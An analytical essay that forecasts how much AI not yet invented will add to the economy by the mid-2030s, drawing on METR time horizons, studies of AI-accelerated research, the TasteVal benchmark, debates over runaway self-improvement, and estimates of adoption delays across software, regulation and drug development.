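METR hires skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to attempt a set of tasks, and defines each task's length as the average time of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. It measures how hard a task the agent can do rather than how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents that succeed are usually several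 times faster than people.

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase every year. If the horizon kept growing at that pace from 27 hours, it would reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, in about October 2028. At the earlier pace, it would do so in mid-2030.

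The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But a plausible systematic error in those times could more than double the horizons or cut them by more than half. The data are weakest for long tasks. In its January update, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

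Doubling the length of a task also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this difference can't explain why the horizon has doubled faster since then.

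*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' spending on computing. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, but the prediction runs through 2027.

### Why value grows more slowly than task length

A model with ten times the time horizon isn't ten times as valuable. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares them to work given to a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and it found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had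 mixed results on the rest. An employer who can't predict which tasks the model will fail has to check all of them.

OpenAI and Google have published data on the tasks their own staff give to AI, and the horizons are far shorter than those based on METR's results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap probably comes from staff requests that nobody could have fulfilled, which a benchmark leaves out.

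If the gap stayed constant, a factor of 33 would be a delay of only 18 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October 2026. If that continues, METR's trend will be of little use for predicting ordinary work in 2030. However, this record covers only four months at one company, and Anthropic hasn't released comparable data.

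Progress also differs by field. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures that mostly cover programming and math, where developers can check answers automatically. It found no speedup on a fourth measure, for which it had little early data.

The task accounting used for existing systems also implies a limit on the savings from future ones. Labor makes up 57 percent of costs, and AI can help with 60 percent of work, so AI that did all the labor in that work for free would cut the economy's costs by 34 percent. That is less than three times the 12 percent estimated for existing systems before accounting for bottlenecks. Past that point, longer time horizons add value only if AI moves into physical work, produces things nobody was producing before, or speeds up invention.

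### Where past progress came from

Developers have improved language models with more computing power, better data and better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard historical estimate of how much each contributed. It fits an equation to more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023, predicting a model's error from its size, training data and year. The computing power needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months. Even so, more computing power accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement over the period, and better algorithms for the rest.

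The earlier estimate implied that a training run in 2023 was 22,000 times as efficient as one in 2012. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which algorithms had produced this gain. They retrained small models with individual innovations removed and measured how much more computing power each model then needed. Together, the innovations they tested explained less than a factor of 10, and others in the literature added less than another factor of 10.

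Most of the remaining gain came from the switch from recurrent networks to the transformer. The transformer's advantage is modest in small models and grows with the computing power used in training, so most of it did not appear in small experiments. Including this effect, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain. If the transformer supplied 60 percent of algorithmic progress, and algorithms supplied 40 percent of all progress (the top of the range in the 2024 study), then this one invention accounted for 24 percent of all progress. That share is hard to separate from the contribution of chips, because the transformer would have been a small improvement without far more computing power.

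In the years since the transformer, by contrast, better data explained more of the improvement in initial training than better model designs did, Patel (2026) reports in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets from 2019 to 2026 with model designs from the same years. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial examples, which is the kind of steady work that produces successor systems. The comparison leaves out training by reward on checkable problems, which was a new AI method when it first worked in 2024 and has probably contributed more to today's agents than anything since the transformer.

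### The dispute over a missing invention

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models are the wrong foundation for intelligent machines. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed that such a machine needs a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions so that the machine can compare plans before acting. He thinks text contains too little about the physical world for a system to learn a world model from it. In talks he has added that errors compound. If a model has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step, it gets through 100 steps without an error only 37 percent of the time.

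Agents that finish 27-hour programming tasks are strong evidence against the second argument. They run tests and fix many of their mistakes, so one bad step doesn't ruin the rest. The argument about the physical world has held up better, because AI still does little physical work. LeCun acted on that argument when he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, a company that builds world models.

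In *Foom & Doom* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that people can work out entirely new subjects because the brain has a powerful general way of learning, which humanity used to build science and industry from nothing. Language models, in his view, get most of their ability from imitating what people have already worked out. He expects somebody to find a simpler and much stronger method, after which AI could go from unimpressive to superhuman with very little further research. If he is right, forecasters can't use METR's trend or the sales of current models to anticipate the most important AI of the 2030s.

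The proofs AI systems found in 2026 weaken Byrnes's claim about imitation, since nobody had written them down for a model to copy. They don't settle his claim about learning, because a model that proves a theorem still doesn't build a new branch of mathematics from what it learned, as a person might over several years.

Many researchers agreed with LeCun and Byrnes at the start of 2025. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 percent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The best models then had a time horizon of about an hour, so the same people might answer differently now. The survey also asked only about AGI, and successor systems could fall short of that and still add more to output than any new method does.

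In 2025, Bricken and Sholto Douglas expected present methods to carry on. One piece of evidence for this view is that the sources of progress Todd listed that year have all kept working. Douglas also thinks researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because its central mechanism, attention, was already in use. If even the largest invention of the period was a short step from known ideas, a persistent search through combinations of them may find the next large invention.

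Patel has changed his forecast the most. In 2025 he expected it to be years before models could learn on the job. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that early in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence (AI better than the best people in every field) most of a decade away, but that he now expects it by 2030. He still says current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can't edit his videos, but he now thinks AI will soon find whatever is missing.

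### AI that does AI research

The main evidence for Patel's new view comes from inside Anthropic. METR had access to the company's internal data on training and model performance and interviewed its staff. It tracked progress with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, capabilities have advanced about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks AI's own work is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still.)

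Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that including them also rules out an explanation that would fit the public models alone, in which progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

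A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps:

1. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and the computing power used for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, since AI may not be responsible for all of the acceleration.
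2. Better algorithms require both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of computing power for experiments. With the same computing power, labor has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labor still. Cotra's rough guess is 10 times.

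Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close. But the second step depends heavily on the assumption that labor and experiments matter equally. If experiments mattered twice as much as labor, labor would have to rise 8 to 27 times (the cube of 2 to 3) before the third step is applied. An answer that high would be a reason to doubt that AI labor alone caused the acceleration.

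By Anthropic's own count, Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and more than 26 percent in August. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by use of internal coding agents increased their spending on them from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 during the summer. Neither figure measures results, since a company can give AI more work, or pay for more of it, without learning more.

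METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured results in a small randomized trial. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. The trial was a pilot, and the task had a clear score. The trial compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

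### What TasteVal measured

Researchers at Anthropic still choose most of the experiments, so AI that only writes code faster would leave them as the bottleneck. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose experiments well. The model being tested described an experiment in words, and a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code, ran it on one chip and reported the result. The model then decided what to try next. Each run ended once it had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours had passed. The eight tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

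Twenty-four experts also worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model with the best human attempt. If the expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that the model reached in 10, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

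The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. The quality of the final result, regardless of chip time, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, without a similar acceleration. Models are quickly getting better at reaching results that an expert could also reach, but much more slowly at going beyond them. In the 2030s, the ability to match experts would bring forward inventions that researchers were going to make anyway, while inventions that people would not have made for decades depend on the ability to surpass experts.

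Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the AI submissions by originality. Neither these nor about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs contained a component absent from the literature. The experts' submissions had no new components either: 72 percent combined published components, 20 percent tuned a known recipe and 8 percent modified a component. These results suggest that 40 hours on one chip is a poor setting for invention, and they don't show that only people can invent. The transformer's history also suggests that the setting is poor, because the transformer's advantage was small at that scale.

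The tasks are also tidier than real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether a gain was real, while the strongest experts measured the random variation first. Hong saw similar habits in Epoch AI's tests in November, where models relied on first attempts and reused existing ideas.

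TasteVal gave the models their problems, and evidence from other fields suggests that choosing a problem is harder for them. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for people.

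### Patel's argument for superintelligence by 2030

Patel thinks AI research depends less on good questions than other sciences do. A mathematician wants to understand something, so a proof that answers a dull question has little value. An AI company mostly wants a training recipe that works, even without a theory of why. He points to AI's progress in mathematics, where models went from barely solving high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. They did it by persisting and by connecting ideas from different areas, and he expects the same approach to work on algorithms.

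He concludes from this that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. AI would then make as much progress in a single year as from GPT-3 to GPT-6. Superintelligence would follow by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

Cindy Wu objects on the social network X that somebody first has to define progress, and that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a score a model can't cheat. Patel replies that researchers already have good scores. In initial training, the score is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He also suggests testing how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that methods developed for one measurable purpose have often proved useful for others. For example, engineers built the transformer for translation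 and trained the first reasoning models on math and simple programs.

His reply is convincing about general learning ability but less so about skill at particular jobs. A developer can't tell from a better score on video games whether a model will be a good lawyer. METR's staff also found that none of the models' designs for new tests were useful, which suggests that AI isn't yet good at the part of research Wu describes.

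Another commenter, who uses AI at work every day, doubted that Patel does too and said he was seeing nothing of the kind. Patel agrees that current models do most jobs badly. But he argues that AI could become good at AI research before it is good at ordinary work, so disappointing results in offices are weak evidence against his view, though they would be strong evidence against a forecast that existing systems will soon replace office workers.

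### Erdil and Kokotajlo

The objection that most affects the odds concerns computing power. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the 2024 study of algorithmic progress, discusses it with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. They disagree about a software-only singularity. In this scenario, better AI keeps finding better algorithms with a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data, and each improvement speeds up the next for long enough to produce perhaps ten years of progress in six months.

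Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, because he thinks the evidence is too weak to justify a higher estimate. If experiments are the limit, a thousand brilliant AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for the same chips. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and that weaknesses such as models' need for enormous amounts of data will then disappear quickly.

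TasteVal bears on this disagreement because an AI that chooses experiments twice as well reaches the same result in half the time on the same chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the chance that better research judgment alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these extrapolations naive because they assume that judgment on small, tidy tasks improves at the same rate as judgment in the largest laboratories.

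The two men's forecasts are closer than the labels "skeptic" and "believer" suggest. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Someone who agreed with him would still expect AI throughout the 2030s to be much more capable than the models of 2026.

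About 30 percent seems a reasonable probability for runaway progress by 2030. The acceleration at Anthropic is a reason to go above Erdil's range, since even well-informed people hadn't expected it. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The slow improvement in TasteVal's final results and the models' weakness at choosing questions are reasons to stay below Kokotajlo's figure.

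### An estimate of what later AI adds

For the other 70 percent, the task accounting used for existing systems can be extended to 2033. The table gives potential value, meaning the gain if people used AI wherever it is cost-effective, regardless of how long that would take. All the inputs for later AI are judgments.

| | Existing systems | Plus successor systems | Plus new AI methods |
|---|---|---|---|
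| Share of work AI can help with | 60% | 65% | 80% |
| Share of that work where using AI pays | 60% | 85% | 90% |
| Saving in labor cost | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| Labor's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Gain before bottlenecks | 12% | 25% | 35% |
| Share of the gain lost to bottlenecks | Half | A third | A quarter |
| Gain after bottlenecks | 6% | 17% | 26% |

Successor systems mostly raise the values in the second and third rows, because a more reliable model is worth using for more tasks and needs less correction. These systems also lose less of their impact to bottlenecks, because they can do some of the reviewing that now delays software teams. New AI methods are assumed to include learning on the job and robots that cope with unfamiliar places, which would let AI help with much of the work it can't do now.

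On these figures, potential value grows by about 17 percent a year without new methods and 25 percent a year with them, while the time horizon grows tenfold a year. Halving the growth in any one input would change the first two rates by a few percentage points, but potential value would still grow far more slowly than the time horizon.

Successor systems add 11 points, and new methods add another 9 if they arrive in time. Before AI research sped up, Patel gave AI a 50 percent chance of learning on the job by 2032, so a fair guess is that methods this useful have a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2033. Their expected contribution is then about 5 points, or about a third of the growth, with successor systems contributing the other two-thirds. The transformer's share of progress from 2012 to 2023 was a little lower, at roughly a quarter.

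Runaway progress would change both the total value of AI and the share that comes from new technologies. Patel and Kokotajlo both expect AI researchers to remove the weaknesses of current models. A method that first works in 2028 counts as new whether a person or a model finds it. If they are right, most of AI's potential value in the 2030s would come from technologies not yet invented, even on the strict reading.

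## Estimating how soon later inventions can take effect

An AI method that first works in 2030 can account for most of AI's impact in the 2030s only if people put it to use within a few years. The figures for potential value don't include the time adoption takes, which depends largely on what else has to change. Sometimes a company only has to replace the model inside a product its customers already have. Other capabilities are of little use until firms reorganize, regulators rewrite their rules or factories build new machines. A drug that chemists invent with AI's help still has to go through clinical trials.

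### Replacing the model inside a product

Developers change models quickly. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that use of a new model rises fast and levels off within weeks on OpenRouter, a marketplace where many developers buy access to models from different companies. According to *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 also spread quickly, growing from a negligible share in early 2025 to more than half by late that year. The training method behind them first worked in 2024, so models built with it came to account for most of OpenRouter's traffic in little more than a year.

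ChatGPT's users were much slower to adopt the same invention, and hardly any used its "thinking" models in the first year. But *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing a model for each question automatically. Before that, most people had probably left the menu on its default setting.

OpenRouter's traffic exaggerates how readily firms switch models, since customers use it mainly because it makes switching easy. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, added data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and still found frequent turnover among the leading models. Most firms concentrate on one model at a time, but they upgrade as prices fall. The median intelligence score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to a passage from the published article reprinted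 in the German blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues that buyers keep finding older models not good enough. That would explain why firms spend the savings on better models instead of keeping the old ones at a lower price.

Some customers stay with older models. The venture capital firm a16z, in *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, describes early users who keep using a model because it fits their problem, while later users move on to the next model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) finds that old versions of downloadable models remain in use alongside new ones, probably because developers have already built software around the old versions. AI companies eventually withdraw old models, which forces the remaining users to switch.

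Scientists switch models more slowly than programmers. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) took about 108,000 papers that cite language models, selected those that used a model as a research tool, and measured how long after release each model's use peaked. Use peaked after four years for models released in 2019 and after a year and a half for those released in 2023. On average, the time to peak fell by 27 percent with each later release year. The recent figures may be too low, because Trišović had to leave out models whose use was still rising. If the trend continued, use of a model released in 2030 would peak after two months. Most papers take longer than that to publish, so the decline has to slow.

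Users often get a new model without having to decide to adopt it. In *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, says the company uses the same agent software across several products and can switch it between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A firm that has organized its work around such a product gets the next model without reorganizing again.

A new model may be too expensive for most jobs at first, but this rarely lasts. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a model that costs ten times too much becomes affordable in 11 months, and one that costs a hundred times too much in under two years. Benchmark scores are easier to match than real work, so the wait is probably longer. In the journal version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer,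 Fradkin and Tadelis report that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones of similar ability. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that in December 2026 the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public closed models.

A delay of three to 18 months therefore seems reasonable when a better model goes into an existing product, whether the improvement comes from a new AI method or from a larger model built the old way. But the gain is limited to work the product already does.

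### The case for decades

Much of the potential value of later AI depends on people working differently, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such changes take decades. They see a speed limit at every stage from invention to diffusion. Institutions can be especially slow to change. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

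In the July keynote talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) uses software as a test case because programmers adopted AI agents so quickly. Writing and debugging code was only about a third of their work; the rest was deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, a project would take two-thirds as long, and programmers would finish 50 percent more projects. Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured a 20 to 30 percent rise in software releases, which is below that limit.

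Narayanan also separates accuracy from reliability, which includes whether an agent succeeds at the same tasks every time. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy improved sharply, but reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

Firms also have old computer systems to connect, professionals have knowledge they have never written down, and some laws forbid useful applications. Narayanan expects people to deal with these obstacles over a couple of decades, even if models stop improving. He is therefore more optimistic about existing systems than Patel was in 2025. He argues that the economic potential is already there and is "not gated by capability." If he is right, neither old nor new AI will have most of its effect in the 2030s, and the newest inventions will have had the least time to take effect.

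He says the argument holds "unless and until" a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future impact unlike its past impact. He doubts that self-improvement would change the economy quickly, because AI might mainly make itself faster and cheaper, which a computer can measure, and would still face the same laws and old systems. But *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* concedes that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrives. A 30 percent chance of runaway progress by 2030 makes this a large exception.

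AI researchers also seem to expect a long delay, but the survey result that suggests this is poor evidence about diffusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labor, which also requires firms to deploy the machines, was 2116, 69 years later. In the previous survey, a year earlier, the gap was 104 years. Respondents are unlikely to have learned anything in 12 months that showed firms would adopt AI 35 years faster, so they probably hadn't compared their two answers.

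### Whether AI can remove the obstacles

Capable AI might help people get past the obstacles to using it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that if digital research becomes abundant, people will have strong incentives and more money to speed up the remaining physical and regulatory steps, perhaps with AI's help.

AI does seem able to remove some obstacles. An agent can copy records out of an old database, write software to connect it to a new one, and ask employees how they handle unusual cases. Better models may also be more reliable. Narayanan lists reliability among the barriers that laboratories won't solve. That seems wrong, since developers can train for it, and he himself hopes it will improve. AI can do much less about a customer who insists on dealing with a person, or about a licensing law. It could draft a new law in an afternoon, but a legislature would still have to pass it.

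Later inventions also benefit from the changes that firms make for earlier ones. Suppose a hospital spends 2028 putting its records in order, training staff to check AI's work and settling who is liable for its mistakes. It won't have to repeat most of that for a model released in 2032. Similarly, factories that had rearranged their machines around electric motors could install better motors without rearranging them again. The decades that Narayanan describes began with the AI of the 2020s, so an invention made in 2032 need not take as long to have an effect.

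Some of the change could also be sudden. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), Alex Imas and co-authors distinguish competence at individual tasks from coordination within firms. As AI becomes competent at writing, coding or math, wages and prices shift gradually and industries roughly keep their structure. If AI agents become good enough at coordinating with one another, firms could grow differently, and past a critical point employment, wages and market concentration might change abruptly.

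Coordination affects the delay because it would make firms with few employees easier to start. A founder can organize a new company around AI agents from the first day, without having to persuade managers to give up their departments, as an established company must. The new company still has to win customers, which may take months in software and many years in banking.

Inventions that depend on new machines take longer to have an effect. If manufacturers sold 100,000 capable general-purpose robots in 2031 and doubled their sales every year, they would have sold about 25 million by the end of 2038, half of them in that last year. Even with such rapid growth, a method for controlling robots that first worked in 2030 would have most of its effect at the end of the 2030s or later.

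### What double-digit growth would require

The economists Moll and Imas approach the delay from the other end, by asking what would have to be true for AI to raise growth above 10 percent a year soon. They list five conditions, all of which must hold:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
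4. Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

The slow reorganization that Narayanan describes would violate the first condition. The second is less obvious. When something becomes very cheap, people often spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on things AI can't produce more of, such as land or care from another person. Suppose AI makes half the economy grow by 20 percent a year while the other half grows by 1 percent, so that total growth is 10.5 percent. If the automated half shrinks to a fifth of spending because its products are so cheap, total growth falls to 4.8 percent, even though AI is as productive as before. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue more generally in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve.

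The third condition is demand. The economist Diane Coyle objects in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that almost all studies of AI examine how much more firms could produce, and few examine what people would want the extra output for. Firms that doubt they can sell more won't build the data centers and factories that the forecasts assume.

Double-digit growth requires all five conditions to hold. If each had an 80 percent chance and they were independent, all five would hold about a third of the time. The chance would be higher than that because the conditions are related, since AI that could automate research could probably automate much other work too.

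Moll has bet $40,000 on this view, under terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The other side, which includes the philosopher William MacAskill, wins if American output per person rises by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. That side staked $60,000 against a total of $240,000, so it profits on average only if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent.

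AI's impact could be transformative with growth far below 10 percent. Moll and Imas don't call their baseline a forecast, but ten years of growth at 4.5 percent, the middle of its range, would leave the economy about 27 percent richer than ten years at 2 percent. That is more than the 10 to 19 percent estimated for existing systems, so even these sceptics of explosive growth seem to allow that later AI could have a substantial effect within a decade.

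Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a much faster scenario. In its simulation, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of useful tasks, although growth above 30 percent requires automating closer to 50 to 70 percent. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Epoch AI's default is equivalent to about 0.6, which implies much looser bottlenecks than the 0.25 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in software. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers tasks across the whole economy and the second covers the steps of one kind of work. But if the economy-wide elasticity is closer to 0.25, automating 30 percent of tasks would add far less growth. Firms would also need years to automate that much, so the Moll and Imas baseline looks more plausible for most of the 2030s.

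### Drugs and other inventions outside AI

Some of the longest delays are in medicine, where people often hope AI will cure diseases. Epoch AI points out that the drugs regulators will approve by 2030 are already in development. It thinks AI's contributions are unlikely to lead to approved drugs by then under present rules. Narayanan says clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years.

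Faster discovery shortens only part of the time it takes to develop a drug. Suppose a company takes three years to find a molecule and prepare it for the first patient, then eight more for trials and approval. If AI cut the first part to six months, the total would fall from 11 years to eight and a half. A company that started in January 2030 would have an approved drug in mid-2038, and doctors would then need time to start prescribing it. AI could also choose better molecules. Most drugs that enter trials fail, so a company whose candidates succeeded twice as often would get twice as many approved drugs from the same number of trials, but it wouldn't get them any sooner.

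Governments can speed this up. In 2020, regulators authorized the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. Companies overlapped stages of testing that they usually run one after another, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The virus was also spreading so fast that researchers could soon compare infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated people. A trial of an Alzheimer's drug can't go that fast, because researchers have to wait to see whether patients decline.

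The long delay also affects which drugs count as not yet invented. A drug that reaches patients in 2033 is probably a molecule that chemists had made by December 2026. If a drug counts as invented when chemists first make the molecule, this one is an existing technology, even if AI helped to find it. It may be a new technology if invention instead dates from the first trial that showed the drug working. Either way, few drugs that chemists first make in the 2030s will affect many patients before 2040.

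Inventions that need no trials or factories can spread much sooner. A delivery company could start using a better method for planning routes within months, while a new battery material needs a production line and years of safety tests. Physical experiments also limit how much AI can speed up discovery. EconoTimes reports that Ben Jones and co-authors estimate research output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics if AI did all the work that requires no physical activity. In chemistry and biology, it would rise only three- or fourfold.

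### Broad automation or research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's value will come from automating work across the economy, not from research. Epoch AI calls such arguments credible because broad automation may be easier for AI companies and benefit them more.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) explain why broad automation could greatly speed up economic growth. An economy can't quickly double its human workforce, but it can build more chips and run more AI workers on them. If AI can do most jobs, the extra output pays for more chips, which run more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out a roughly tenfold acceleration in growth.

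The case for research is that its benefits accumulate. Automating an office raises productivity once, whereas faster invention raises it again every year. Several leading AI companies have made scientific research an explicit goal, and the fifth of Moll and Imas's conditions shows how much explosive growth depends on research.

Whether AI's contribution to research matters more than its other uses in the 2030s depends largely on how long new results take to affect productivity. Suppose human research adds 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth, and AI doubles the amount of research from January 2030. If every result took effect at once, the extra research would raise productivity by about 10 percent by the end of 2039. With an average delay of seven years, only three years' worth of extra results would take effect by then, raising productivity by about 3 percent. With the same delay,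 the gain would reach about 26 percent by the end of 2059, as much as the potential value estimated for AI in 2033. Erdil and Barnett are therefore probably right about the 2030s, even if research matters more in the long run.

Research on AI itself is an exception, because its results can reach people as quickly as any other new model. Those results count as successor systems or new AI methods, so they don't raise the share of AI-assisted inventions.

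### Plausible delays

The delays in the table run from an invention's first working form to the point where people get about half of its potential value. They are judgments, and the ranges for new capabilities are especially uncertain. The last column shows when an invention would have to exist to have that much effect by 2035, based on the middle guess for its delay. If AI becomes good at removing its own obstacles, reorganizing office work should take closer to three years than ten, but drug trials would shorten much less.

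The same invention can take effect sooner in some uses than in others. The ability to learn on the job, for example, could improve a company's existing AI assistant within months, but the company could still need years to reorganize before the assistant took over whole jobs.

| Route to use | Plausible delay | Middle guess | Must first work by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better model in an existing product | 3 to 18 months | 1 year | 2034 |
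| New capability that needs reorganized office work | 3 to 10 years | 5 years | 2030 |
| New capability that needs new regulation | 5 to 15 years | 8 years | 2027 |
| New capability that needs new machines | 5 to 15 years | 8 years | 2027 |
| AI-assisted invention in software | 6 months to 3 years | 2 years | 2033 |
| AI-assisted material or device | 5 to 15 years | 10 years | 2025 |
| AI-assisted drug | 8 to 15 years | 11 years | 2024 |

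## Combining the estimates into a forecast

AI that hasn't been invented yet will probably have more potential value than existing systems, but people will have had less time to put it to use by 2035. A simple forecasting model can weigh these two effects against each other. The forecaster first has to decide how to divide the credit when old and new AI produce something together, because that choice alone can reverse the answer.

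### Dividing the credit

Suppose existing systems by themselves would add 10 units to output. Later inventions by themselves would add nothing, because they are all additions to existing models, such as a memory that lets a model learn on the job. Together they would add 30 units. A forecaster who uses a frozen-progress estimate credits existing systems with the 10 units they would add alone and later inventions with the other 20, and so attributes 67 percent of the impact to technologies not yet invented.

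The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group produces among its members, gives 33 percent. The forecaster works out how much each of the two would have added if it had arrived first and if it had arrived second, then averages those two amounts.

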